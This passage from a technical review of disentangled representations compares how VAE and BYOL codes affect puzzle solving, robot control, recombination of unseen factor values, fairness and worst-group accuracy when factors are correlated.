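The 2024 study largely reproduced the original finding about the FactorVAE score, but it measured informativeness differently. Van Steenkiste and colleagues had used a "one versus rest" classifier, which trains a separate yes-or-no rule for each value of a factor. This can work badly for a factor such as size. If the code places sizes along a line, small and large objects lie on opposite sides of the medium ones, so no single linear threshold separates "medium" from the rest. Nai and colleagues fitted all the values jointly with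 multinomial logistic regression, which can handle that case, and got higher accuracy from the same codes.

Nai and colleagues also tried a small neural network as the reader. It predicted the factors about equally well from all the codes, so its accuracy correlated only weakly with puzzle accuracy. They took this as a reason to prefer the linear reader. Choosing a measure partly because it correlates well with the outcome risks some circularity, although multinomial regression is a standard way to predict a factor with several values.

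The result from the small neural network also helps reconcile the two studies. If a nonlinear reader can recover the factors about equally well from every VAE code, the codes mostly contain the same information and differ in how they arrange it. Van Steenkiste and colleagues would then be right that arrangement matters. But the arrangement seems to help because a weighted sum of coordinates can recover each factor, which is a weaker requirement than giving each factor its own coordinate.

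Among the BYOL codes, logistic-regression accuracy again predicted relation network accuracy well, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.78 over the 10,000 steps. MIG correlated negatively with relation network accuracy throughout, so codes with more concentrated factors tended to do worse. Code length may explain part of this. Longer codes tend to repeat a factor in several coordinates, which lowers MIG, and they also give a linear classifier more features to use.

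### Comparing equally informative codes

In the VAE codes, disentanglement correlated with informativeness, measured by logistic-regression accuracy, to a degree that depended on the disentanglement metric. The correlation was 0.67 for the BetaVAE score, 0.65 for the FactorVAE score, 0.25 for DCI disentanglement and 0.06 for MIG. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores were also the two that best predicted puzzle accuracy at 10,000 steps.

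To separate the two properties, Nai and colleagues compared each code with the five codes closest to it in logistic-regression accuracy:

adjusted score = score − average score of the five neighbours

If a code has a FactorVAE score of 0.90 and its equally informative neighbours average 0.80, its adjusted score is 0.10. The question is whether codes that are more disentangled than such neighbours also lead to better puzzle accuracy.

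The adjustment removes the influence of informativeness from the disentanglement score but leaves it in the puzzle accuracy, where it can drown out a smaller effect. A partial correlation removes it from both. It can be calculated from the published correlations as

(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

where a is the correlation between disentanglement and puzzle accuracy, b the one between disentanglement and informativeness, and c the one between informativeness and puzzle accuracy. For the FactorVAE score on Shapes3D, b is 0.65.

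| FactorVAE score and puzzle accuracy | 1,000 steps | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation network, unadjusted | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Relation network, adjusted by neighbours | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Relation network, partial correlation | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Transformer, unadjusted | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Transformer, partial correlation | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

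With 180 encoders, chance produces a correlation beyond ±0.15 about one time in twenty. For the relation network, both methods leave a modest advantage for disentangled codes up to about 2,000 steps, or 64,000 puzzles, and almost none after that. MIG gives the clearest evidence that the axes themselves helped, because it barely overlaps with informativeness. At 1,000 steps, its correlation with accuracy was 0.36 before adjustment and 0.28 after. By 2,000 steps, the adjusted correlation had fallen to 0.09.

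The early advantage seems to depend on the solver. It disappears with the Transformer, for which even the unadjusted correlation with MIG was −0.17 at 1,000 steps. The relation network is also weak by later standards. *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2020) extended the network and raised accuracy on Barrett and colleagues' original puzzles from 62.6% to 98.0%.

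### Whether to hold informativeness constant

Adjusting for informativeness is fair if some encoders just happen to produce codes that are both more readable and more disentangled. It is too strict if separating the factors makes the codes more readable. For example, a penalty on total correlation might move colour and shape into separate coordinates, allowing a linear model to read both. Comparing only codes with equal readability would hide this benefit of the penalty.

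Correlations across trained encoders don't show which of these two accounts is right, because disentanglement wasn't randomly assigned. BYOL can produce readable factors without separating them coordinate by coordinate, so separation is at most one way to make factors readable.

The effect of the axes is easier to isolate. One could train the same solvers on a well-disentangled code and on a randomly rotated copy of it. Any difference in learning speed would have to come from the axes, as in the simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues. Neither puzzle study reports this test.

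### What BYOL's image changes give away

BYOL learns from altered copies of an image, and a person has to choose the alterations. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) points out that this choice draws on knowledge of what should stay the same, and is arguably a form of weak supervision. If so, BYOL had an advantage over the VAEs.

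Their experiments on rendered objects show how much the choice of alteration can matter. They used a related method that pulls together the codes of two altered copies of an image and pushes apart the codes of different images. The encoder learned to discard whatever the alteration changed. With colour distortion alone, the code explained only 1% of the variance in background hue. With large random crops alone, it explained all of that variance but only 9% of the variance in the object's position.

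Nai and colleagues used different settings for each image set. For Shapes3D, they turned off random cropping and converted between 30% and 90% of the copies to greyscale, depending on the run. For dSprites, they allowed crops down to 60% of the image's area and converted at most 20% of the copies to greyscale. These settings reflect some knowledge of the images but don't obviously help with the puzzles. Three of the six Shapes3D factors are colours, which greyscale copies should teach the encoder to ignore, and cropping dSprites images changes the object's apparent size and position.

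A linear model can read the BYOL codes accurately, which shows that most of this information survived on Shapes3D. This may be because BYOL compares the two copies only after extra layers, which it discards after training. Those layers can remove colour while the encoder beneath them keeps it. Supervision through the alterations therefore explains BYOL's results less convincingly than it first appears to, though someone with an unfamiliar image set would still have to choose the settings.

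### The fairness results revisited

An earlier study had linked disentanglement to fairer predictions, and Nai and colleagues checked whether informativeness could also explain that link. They trained logistic regression on 10,000 labelled Shapes3D images to predict one factor and treated another factor as sensitive. Their unfairness score measures how much the distribution of predictions shifts when the sensitive factor takes a particular value, averaged over its values and over all pairs of factors.

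Among the VAE codes, unfairness correlated negatively with logistic-regression accuracy (−0.96) and the FactorVAE score (−0.60), but had almost no correlation with MIG (−0.03). Among the BYOL codes, unfairness also correlated negatively with logistic-regression accuracy (−0.97), but it correlated positively with the FactorVAE score and MIG.

This strong correlation is partly a result of the experimental setup. The factors in Shapes3D are independent, so a predictor that is always right gives the same distribution of answers for every value of the sensitive factor, and its unfairness is zero. The accuracy and unfairness scores also came from the same type of classifier. The reanalysis still shows that accurate prediction is enough for fairness in this setting, with or without separate coordinates. It is weaker evidence about data with correlated factors.

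### Later codes that spread factors out

*Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* returned to the puzzles in 2024 with a code that spreads each factor over many coordinates. After only 100 steps of training the encoder, solvers using its codes reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for the best competing method. This shows that a useful encoder can be trained quickly, but it doesn't show that the solver needs fewer puzzles, because the 100 steps don't measure the solver's training.

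The theoretical paper *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a model that generalizes perfectly to new combinations of concepts must represent each concept as a separate linear component of its code. This requirement is also weaker than one coordinate per factor, and both the rotated and the separated toy codes meet it.

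Forcing the factors into a few coordinates can also reduce accuracy. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) compares ten-number disentangled codes with the much longer features of the pretrained image model they are based on. On WHOI15, a data set with several cells in each image, classifiers did worse with the disentangled codes, possibly because ten numbers were too few to cover all the factors.

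## Experiments on unseen factor values and combinations

The factor-reading and puzzle experiments drew test images from the same distribution as the training images, but the robustness half of the hypothesis is about test images from a different distribution. A predictor trained to locate red cubes should also locate blue ones, and a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles should recognise a blue square. If colour has its own coordinate in the representation, a new colour changes nothing else, so a predictor that doesn't use that coordinate should be unaffected.

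This argument assumes that the encoder still produces accurate codes for the new images. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes two cases. Suppose an encoder learns from unlabelled images of red and blue objects, and a predictor then learns from labelled images of red objects only.

- If the test images show blue objects, only the predictor is out of distribution. The encoder has seen blue objects before.
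- If the test images show green objects, the encoder is out of distribution too.

In the first case, the code still has the properties that its disentanglement score measured, and the test shows whether the predictor benefits from them. In the second, the encoder might encode a green object as if it had a different shape or position, and a score computed on familiar colours cannot rule this out.

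### Locating a cube of an unseen colour

Dittadi and colleagues rendered one million images of a robot finger next to a cube and took 1,809 photographs of the real apparatus. Seven factors vary: the angles of the finger's three joints, the cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its colour. The finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor, so some combinations never occur and the factors are partly correlated.

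They trained 1,080 β-VAEs on simulated images that included only eight of the twelve cube colours. Half of the models learned from single images and half from pairs that differ in exactly one factor, a form of weak supervision. The network from the 12,000-model study did not capture all seven factors, so they built a much deeper one. The cube's rotation and the lowest joint were the hardest to learn, probably because changing them alters few pixels.

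Of the models trained on image pairs, 29% had a DCI disentanglement above 0.99, while the models trained on single images learned entangled codes. Any benefit that appears only at very high disentanglement therefore comes from weak supervision, and a user with only single unlabelled images would not get it.

For each code, the researchers trained boosted trees and small neural networks on 10,000 labelled images to predict the factors. They tested these predictors in five ways and averaged the error over every factor except colour.

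| Labelled training images | Test images | Has the encoder seen such images? |
|---|---|---|
| Red cubes | The seven other familiar colours | Yes |
| Four colours from one end of the colour range | Four from the other end | Yes |
| Every second colour | The four colours in between | Yes |
| All eight familiar colours | Four new colours | No |
| All eight familiar colours | Photographs of the real robot | No |

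In the first three tests, models using more disentangled codes had lower errors. The correlation was strong for the trees and mild for the neural networks, which improved mainly when disentanglement was very high. With the most disentangled codes, the errors were very low in nearly all of these tests.

When the encoder was out of distribution, disentanglement mattered much less. Some correlation remained for trees on the four new colours, but on the photographs it was minor at best. Adding noise to the training images helped more. The half of the encoders trained this way had clearly lower errors than the others in the last two tests and the same errors in the first three. With these encoders, predictors trained only in simulation could locate the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of its range on each axis.

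The result for familiar colours has the same weakness as the early puzzle results. The more disentangled codes were also more informative, in that trees predicted the factors from them more accurately even without any change of colour. Dittadi and colleagues did not correct for this difference in informativeness.

### Why tree learners gain the most

The toy code shows why the type of predictor matters. Suppose a predictor is trained to tell squares from circles using only labelled images of red objects.

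In the separated code, the colour coordinate is +1 for every training image, so a decision tree cannot split on it. The tree splits on the shape coordinate instead and classifies all the blue objects correctly.

In the rotated code, red squares are at (0, 1.41) and red circles at (−1.41, 0), so a decision tree can separate them using either coordinate. A tree that splits the first coordinate at −0.7 labels every blue object a square, and one that splits the second at 0.7 labels every blue object a circle. Both trees classify all red objects correctly but only 50% of blue ones.

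A linear classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from both groups avoids this problem. On the rotated code it uses the sum of the coordinates, which depends only on shape, so it classifies blue objects correctly too. This works because the toy code is only rotated. With nonlinear mixing, a boundary that fits the red objects might fail on the blue ones.

Dittadi and colleagues explain their results similarly, and add that a neural network with enough data and capacity can learn to separate the factors mixed together in a representation.

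### Robots that learn from frozen codes

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) used the same robot but studied control instead of prediction. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a *policy* by trial and error to earn a higher reward. Here the policy is a small neural network that chooses the robot's movements.

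They trained 240 encoders, half β-VAEs and half Ada-GVAEs, which learn from image pairs. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on their codes. Most policies learned to reach for a cube, and the rest learned the harder task of pushing it to a target. Each policy also received the joint angles and velocities directly, so it needed the code mainly to find the cube. During policy training, the cube appeared in four of the eight colours that the encoder had seen.

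On the reaching task, some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with reward for the other four familiar colours, but none correlated with reward for colours new to the encoder. The weak correlation disappeared when Träuble and colleagues compared each code's reward with that of the five codes closest to it in informativeness. The puzzle reanalysis used a similar adjustment.

The study also bears on sample efficiency, because each training step requires more experience. After 20,000 steps, or about 120 attempts at reaching the cube, the rank correlation between DCI disentanglement and reward on the training colours was 0.54 in one set of policies and 0.40 in another. After adjustment for informativeness, the correlations were 0.08 and −0.12. Policies with more disentangled codes tended to learn faster early on, but among equally informative codes, disentanglement had little association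 with early reward.

One of the two sets of policies had an L1 penalty on the first layer, so in theory it could use separate coordinates. The penalty generally improved performance with unseen colours, but the improvement had no clear relation to disentanglement. This may be partly because the codes had only ten coordinates, as in the 12,000-model study.

A more direct measurement predicted success much better. The researchers trained a small network to read the factors from codes of familiar images, then measured how accurately it read them from codes of images with new colours. For fully trained reaching policies, the rank correlation between this accuracy and the reward with new colours was 0.89 in one set and 0.80 in the other. Someone with a few labelled images from the new conditions can therefore choose an encoder by testing it on them, without a disentanglement score.

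Many policies also coped with larger changes. When the researchers replaced the cube with a sphere, a shape that neither the encoders nor the policies had seen, every tested policy got within 5 cm of it on average if the sphere had a colour from training. Almost 70% did when the colour was also new to the encoder. On the real robot, with no further training, about 80% of 50 selected policies got within 5 cm of a green or blue cube. Reaching for an object depends much more on its position than on its exact shape, so the sphere results don't show that the encoders represented the new shape correctly.

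### Missing combinations of familiar values

A test can use a factor value that the training data lack, such as a new colour, or a new combination of familiar values. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) compared both kinds of test in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, using image reconstruction on dSprites and Shapes3D. They removed images from the training set in three ways, which the table describes for dSprites.

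| Condition | Images missing from training | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | Ellipses in one corner, within one range of sizes and one of rotations | About 1 in 243 |
| Recombination to range | All squares in the right half | 1 in 6 |
| Extrapolation | All shapes in the right half | 1 in 2 |

The models were ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs, whose codes ranged from entangled to fairly well disentangled. Regardless of the degree of disentanglement, all the models could reconstruct the missing images in the first condition, and none could in the other two.

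Disentanglement did affect how the models failed. Given a square on the right, the more entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. On Shapes3D, where training omitted one shape in half of the object colours, the models also replaced the missing combination with a familiar one.

None of these codes was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder directly on the true factor values. This decoder also failed to generate the missing combinations. A perfectly disentangled code was therefore not enough for the decoder to recombine familiar values.

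They then tried a task that forces a model to combine factors. The model receives two images and an instruction, such as "shape", and has to redraw the first image with the shape of the second. This led to highly disentangled codes in some cases, but the pattern of failures stayed the same:

| Condition | Disentanglement score | Error on training images | Error on missing combinations or values |
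|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Recombination to range | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The error is the negative log-likelihood of the correct image, so lower is better. Montero and colleagues concluded that the models fill small gaps by interpolating between similar images. An ellipse missing from one corner has near neighbours in the training set with slightly different positions or sizes, but a square in the middle of the missing half has none.

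### Whether the encoder or the decoder fails

A classifier doesn't use the decoder, so these results would matter little for classification if the encoder gave correct codes for missing combinations and only the decoder failed.

Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, therefore examined the codes directly. They used the two-image task again to obtain very highly disentangled codes, and removed a range of combinations of factor values from dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D. For each factor, they found the matching coordinate and compared its values for training images with its values for images of the missing combinations.

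The encoders mapped the missing combinations to the wrong positions in the latent space. On dSprites, the codes for squares on the right overlapped with codes for other images from training, and the same happened on Shapes3D. On MPI3D the shifts were smaller, but the codes for missing combinations were more spread out and drifted further from their correct positions as the factor values got further from familiar ones.

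The models mostly got colour and position right and made their largest errors on shape. This makes sense because the pixels that show an object's outline change completely when it moves or turns, while a change of colour does not change the outline. Factors that are separate in the representation can still interact in the pixels, and the encoder has to undo that interaction for combinations it has never seen.

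So the encoder and the decoder both contribute to the failures. The 2021 experiment with true factor values shows that a decoder can fail even with a perfect code, and the 2022 study shows that the encoder often produces the wrong code for a new combination. Montero and colleagues also cite a comparison of 17 learning approaches that had moderate success with new combinations on simple artificial images and much less on realistic ones.

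### Classifying new combinations

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, argued that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to what the encoder has learned, so they tested classification instead. They removed one pairing of shape and size from the data, trained an encoder on the remaining images, and trained a small neural network to predict shape and size from the codes. They tested only on images with the missing pairing.

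The table gives their results for Shapes3D, rescaled so that 0% is no better than guessing. The comparison columns show accuracy when the test images were a random sample. MTD uses factor labels to train the encoder.

| Method | Shape, new pairing | Shape, random sample | Size, new pairing | Size, random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 33.0% | 96.3% | 67.7% | 96.9% |
| β-TCVAE | 29.4% | 96.5% | 77.5% | 96.8% |
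| FactorVAE | 0.9% | 89.5% | 6.4% | 95.7% |
| MTD | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.5% | 100.0% |

On dSprites, no method predicted the shape in new pairings better than chance. On MPI3D, the β-VAE predicted the shape almost as well for new pairings as for a random sample (89.0% compared with 90.5%), but its accuracy on size fell from 77.4% to 3.7%.

It is unclear how much of this drop the encoder causes. If the training set has no small squares, the predictor can learn that small objects are never squares, and it may then misclassify a small square even when the code is correct. Mahon and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely because linear classifiers, which can't represent such an exception exactly, mostly did even worse. But a linear classifier can still learn that squares are rarer among small objects, and it is also less accurate on these codes in general.

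They did find that better-disentangled codes handled new pairings better, contrary to the 2021 study. Across the three image sets, accuracy on new pairings correlated with DCI disentanglement (0.46) and DCI informativeness (0.54). It correlated most strongly (0.85) with a new score that measures how accurately a single coordinate predicts each factor. A code needs both alignment and information to do well on that score, so this correlation can't show which of the two explains the higher accuracy.

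*Vector-based Representation is the Key* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares versions of four methods that represent each factor with a single number to versions that use a vector of several numbers. The encoders trained on a random 10% of the images, and simple predictors then learned from 500 labels. The accuracies below are for Shapes3D images with unseen combinations of factor values.

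| Method | DCI, single numbers | DCI, vectors | Accuracy, single numbers | Accuracy, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.55 | 39% | 96% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.31 | 47% | 98% |
| Structural autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.63 | 90% | 98% |
| VCT (a transformer) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 58% | 80% |

Vectors improved accuracy with every method, even though they roughly halved the disentanglement of β-TCVAE. With only 500 labels, the extra capacity helped the predictors more than the weaker disentanglement hurt them.

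This test was much easier than one with a missing range of factor values, because each Shapes3D image has 51 neighbours that differ from it in only one factor, and a random 10% sample contains about five of them. The 98% accuracy therefore shows that the encoders could fill many small gaps, which the models in the 2021 study also did well.

### Why separate inputs do not ensure recombination

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies the decoder's failure in a simple setting. A network receives x and y coordinates through separate inputs and has to draw a blurred spot at that position. The training set includes every value of x and every value of y, but no spots in one region of the image, such as the centre.

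For positions in the missing region, the network usually drew several spots instead of one. Liang and colleagues found that its output was close to a sum of two memorised patterns, one from training images with the same x and one from those with the same y. The inputs were perfectly separate, but the later layers mixed them again. Ordinary training does not discourage this, because a network that memorises combinations can fit the training images as well as one that has learned a general rule.

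They found two ways to prevent it, both of which make the network represent each coordinate as a pattern in the image. The first gives each coordinate value its own image-sized grid of weights and penalises complicated patterns in the grid. The second adds training images that show a single coordinate, such as a vertical stripe for a value of x, so the network can place a spot where two stripes cross.

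The stripes greatly reduced the data required. To reach 90% accuracy on images N pixels wide, training on spots alone took a number of examples that grew with N³, while training on both took only 2N stripes and about 7N spots. Liang and colleagues caution that this is a toy task and that they have not shown the same gains on realistic images.

Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, built the separation into the network's operations as well as its input. They describe an object by *roles*, such as shape and colour, and *fillers*, such as square and red. Each role has a vector r and each filler a vector f, and the object is the sum

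O = Σ rⱼ ⊗ fⱼ

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. With r = (1, 0) for shape and r = (0, 1) for colour, O is a table with the shape in its first row and the colour in its second. Multiplying O by a role vector returns the matching row, whatever the other row contains. A layer that learns to replace the colour row can therefore do so for any shape.

They tested one such layer on copying an object while taking one property from a second object. Training omitted red squares in one version, squares on one side of the image in another, and large objects on that side in a third. In all three, the new layer had a lower average loss over five runs on the missing combinations than an ordinary attention layer or a residual network. It also did better when the researchers added a component to the code that mixed two factors.

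The inputs were built by hand from the true factors, and the layer's structure closely matches the task. The result supports the view that the network after the code must also keep the factors apart, but it does not address the encoder errors found in 2022. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) instead uses images to test slot attention, which gives each object in a scene its own part of the code. Slot attention succeeded in the missing-range condition, where the VAEs had failed, but it still had trouble with familiar shapes in new rotations.

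### What missing combinations imply for rare groups

A group with no training examples is the extreme case of a small group, and it also leaves a whole range of factor combinations out of training. A training set without blue squares, for example, lacks them in every size, position and rotation, so success on small gaps in the training data is weak evidence of how a classifier will treat blue squares.

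The effect of a missing group depends on whether it is missing only from the labelled images or from the encoder's training images too. Unlabelled images are usually cheaper to collect, and if the encoder trains on some that include blue squares, only the predictor is out of distribution. In that case, disentangled codes were associated with lower errors, at least for tree-based predictors. If the encoder has never seen a blue square, its code for one may be wrong, and retraining the predictor on the same labels will not fix that. These experiments removed combinations completely, so they don't show how many unlabelled examples would be enough.

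The robot experiments were also easier than the worst-group problem in one respect. The cube's colour gave no information about its position, so using colour would not have improved a predictor's accuracy. A missing pairing makes colour informative. In the toy training set of 1,000 images, a shape coordinate that is right 96% of the time is reliable enough that the best predictor relies on shape. If the 25 blue squares are removed, however, every blue training image shows a circle, so the predictor that best fits the training distribution labels all blue objects as circles and misclassifies every blue square.

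If the shape coordinate were always right, shape alone would fit the training labels perfectly. A learner biased towards using few coordinates would then ignore colour and could classify blue squares without any labelled examples of them, as long as the encoder encoded their shape correctly.

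## Experiments with factors correlated in the training data

In the robot experiments, the cube's colour was unrelated to its position. Several other studies made two factors correlated in the training images and measured how much this harmed the learned representation or the classifier.

### What a correlation does to the code

In their 2020 study, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to see whether existing methods could separate correlated factors, even though their theory predicted that an entangled code would fit such data better. In each training set they linked one pair of factors. If c₁ and c₂ are the values of the two factors, scaled to run from 0 to 1, they drew each combination with probability proportional to

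exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²)

A small σ keeps the values of the two correlated factors close together. The experiments used σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, which give correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and compared the results with those from uncorrelated data. All other factors varied independently.

The correlated factors were object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D, rotation and horizontal position in dSprites, and the two movements of the robot arm in MPI3D. In two further versions of Shapes3D, object colour was correlated with size or with viewing angle. On each training set, 180 unsupervised models were trained using the six VAE methods from the 12,000-model study.

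When the correlation was strong, two coordinates of the representation typically jointly encoded the two correlated factors. On Shapes3D, one coordinate followed the main trend, in which size and viewing angle increase together, and the other followed departures from it.

As in the toy example, an independence penalty is lower for the entangled code, which rotates the factors by 45 degrees. If two Gaussian factors z₁ and z₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the rotated coordinates (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are independent, so their total correlation is zero. The separated code has a total correlation of −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²), or 0.74 bits.

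Träuble and colleagues also scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the code. A higher score means more entanglement.

| Image set | Pair of factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Linked pair | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D | Median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites | Linked pair | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
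| dSprites | Median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D | Linked pair | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MPI3D | Median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Correlation badly damaged disentanglement on Shapes3D and did much less damage on the other two image sets. Only the correlated pair of factors was affected, and the weakest correlation did little harm. Standard disentanglement scores, which cover all the factors at once, did not reveal the problem. A model can therefore score well even if it entangles the label with the attribute most likely to mislead a classifier.

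### Rare combinations in an entangled code

Träuble and colleagues then chose the model with the best DCI disentanglement from the Shapes3D models trained on the strongest correlation. It had separated every factor except size and viewing angle. They gave it images of large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with practically zero probability in its training data.

The model reconstructed these images correctly, and its codes for them followed the same pattern as the training codes. In a plot of the two shared coordinates, lines through the codes of training images with equal size and lines through those with equal angle formed a slanted grid. The codes for the new combinations of size and angle extended that grid.

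By contrast, the encoders studied by Montero and colleagues often put missing combinations in the wrong place. The choice of factors may explain some of the difference, because those encoders made their largest errors on shape, and none of the pairs that Träuble and colleagues linked included shape. The closest analysis here also covered only one model, chosen because it had separated the other factors well.

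Like the rotated toy code, a slanted grid is entangled but still informative, and it stays informative even for rare combinations of factors. An entangled code therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a classifier from handling the rare groups, but a classifier trained on the same correlated images may still rely on the misleading factor. Träuble and colleagues did not train classifiers on misleading labels, so their results describe the code, not worst-group accuracy.

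### Repairing the code with 100 labels or with image pairs

Someone who knows which two factors are linked can correct the code after training. Träuble and colleagues did this with a small set of images labelled with the values of both factors:

1. Train boosted trees to predict the two factors from the code, and find the coordinate that matters most for each.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts both factors from these two coordinates.
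3. Replace the two coordinates with the two predictions.

A linear correction using 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score of the correlated pair of factors in Shapes3D from 0.38 to 0.17 for the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 for the next strongest. Other pairs scored 0.08. With 10,000 labels, the score for the strongest correlation was still 0.15, so the linear correction limited the improvement rather than the number of labels.

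Linear regression also fails if the entanglement involves more than two coordinates or if a factor has no natural order, as with colour categories. A small neural network did better in these cases. But the procedure assumes that somebody has identified the suspect pair of factors and labelled both. That person could instead use the labels to build a balanced training set for the classifier, but the study does not compare the two approaches.

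Training on image pairs does not require naming the factors. Träuble and colleagues trained β-VAEs with the Ada-GVAE method on pairs that differed in exactly one factor. When that factor was one of the correlated ones, they drew both of its values from the range that the correlation allowed, so no pair contained a combination absent from the ordinary training data. The two images in such a pair usually differed only slightly.

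Even so, the models trained on pairs were consistently much better disentangled than the unsupervised ones, and many had a perfect DCI score at every correlation strength. A small change in size alone moves the code in the direction that represents size, even if the data set contains no large objects at small angles. The pairs therefore provide evidence, missing from the unlabelled images, that one factor can change while the other stays fixed.

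Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs may be impossible to collect when the misleading attribute is a person's sex or ethnicity. Nobody can photograph the same person with only that attribute changed.

### Conditional independence on digits and faces

Funke and colleagues (2021) used more supervision, with labels for both correlated attributes, and tested the effect on predictions. They gave theoretical reasons to prefer conditional independence, which applies only among examples with the same attribute value, to full independence.

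The weights in their linear example, which has a noisy reading of each of two correlated factors, show what goes wrong with full independence. These are the weights for predicting one factor:

| Training objective | Weight on the factor's own reading | Weight on the other factor's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Prediction error and independence | 1.07 | −0.46 |
| Prediction error and conditional independence | 1 | 0 |

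Ordinary training uses the second reading to compensate for noise in the first, which helps only while the correlation holds. The independence penalty overcorrects by subtracting part of the second reading, which makes the two predictions uncorrelated even though the factors are correlated. Conditional independence leaves each prediction dependent on its own reading.

Images have no such exact solution, so Funke and colleagues approximated the condition by shuffling:

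1. The encoder produces a code and divides it into blocks, one for each attribute.
2. A linear classifier on each block predicts its attribute.
3. From each batch, take the images that share one attribute value, such as all the smiling faces. Keep the smile block of each image and exchange the other block between images.
4. A second network learns to distinguish the shuffled codes from the real ones, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.

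The unconditional version exchanges blocks across the whole batch. In the toy training set, that would raise the share of unusual combinations from 5% to 50%. The second network could easily detect the change, and the encoder could prevent detection only by hiding some of the information about shape or colour.

Funke and colleagues' first image task used pairs of handwritten digits, each a 3 or an 8, with grey patches covering part of each digit. Matching pairs were common in training. When a patch hides the part that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, a model can copy the neighbouring digit, which usually works in training but often fails when mismatched pairs are common. When the correlation changed, accuracy fell with ordinary training and with the unconditional penalty, but stayed fairly steady with the conditional penalty. The researchers added the patches because ordinary training already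 did well on clear digits, which fits the earlier calculation that a correlation is most harmful when the core factor is hard to read.

The second task used CelebA, a large collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. The researchers selected 10,260 training images in which the labels "male" and "smiling" had a correlation of 0.8, so most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. Subtracting their reported error rates from 100% gives the accuracy for each group on images with the same correlation:

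| Training objective | Non-smiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Non-smiling men (rare) | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 96% | 95% | 67% | 51% | 51% |
| Prediction error and independence | 76% | 72% | 89% | 74% | 72% |
| Prediction error and conditional independence | 91% | 91% | 81% | 75% | 75% |

Conditional independence raised worst-group accuracy by 24 percentage points and lowered accuracy in the common groups by four or five points. The unconditional penalty improved worst-group accuracy almost as much, which one would not expect from the theory alone, but it lowered accuracy in the common groups by 20 points or more. The pattern was similar on faces with their natural mix of attributes, where worst-group accuracy was 49%, 69% and 71% for the three objectives.

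These results measure worst-group accuracy directly and favour a form of disentanglement, but they don't support the original hypothesis because the encoder learned from labels for both attributes. Those labels could also be used to reweight or balance the groups, so the table doesn't show that disentanglement is the best use of them. The encoder was also a small network working on images of 64 by 64 pixels, and the comparison on faces included only these three objectives.

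Funke and colleagues also tested how many labels the method needs. They reduced the labels for each attribute from 10,260 to 5,130, 2,565, 1,026 and 513, and chose the labelled images separately for the two attributes. The conditional penalty still outperformed the other two objectives when the correlation changed. Its shuffling step needs only one label per image, which is a practical advantage over methods that need to know an image's group. With 513 labels per attribute, only about 26 images would have both labels.

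The method's shuffling works only for categorical attributes, and the computation grows with the number of attributes and the number of values each can take. The method also conflicts with the usual VAE objective, which pushes all coordinates towards independence, so Funke and colleagues used encoders without a decoder.

The face experiment also shows how much the choice of disentanglement score matters when attributes are correlated in training. On uncorrelated test images, with one coordinate per attribute, DCI disentanglement was 0.46 for ordinary training, 0.60 with the independence penalty and 0.81 with the conditional penalty. The FactorVAE score was at or very near 1.0 for all three, so comparing those scores would not have identified the model that neglected the rare groups.

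### Later methods for correlated factors

Two later approaches try to avoid the conflict between assuming independent factors and training on correlated ones. One, the factorised-support method by Roth and colleagues (2022), improved disentanglement scores by more than 60% over earlier methods in some tests with correlated factors. They also found that it could help classification when the test distribution changed.

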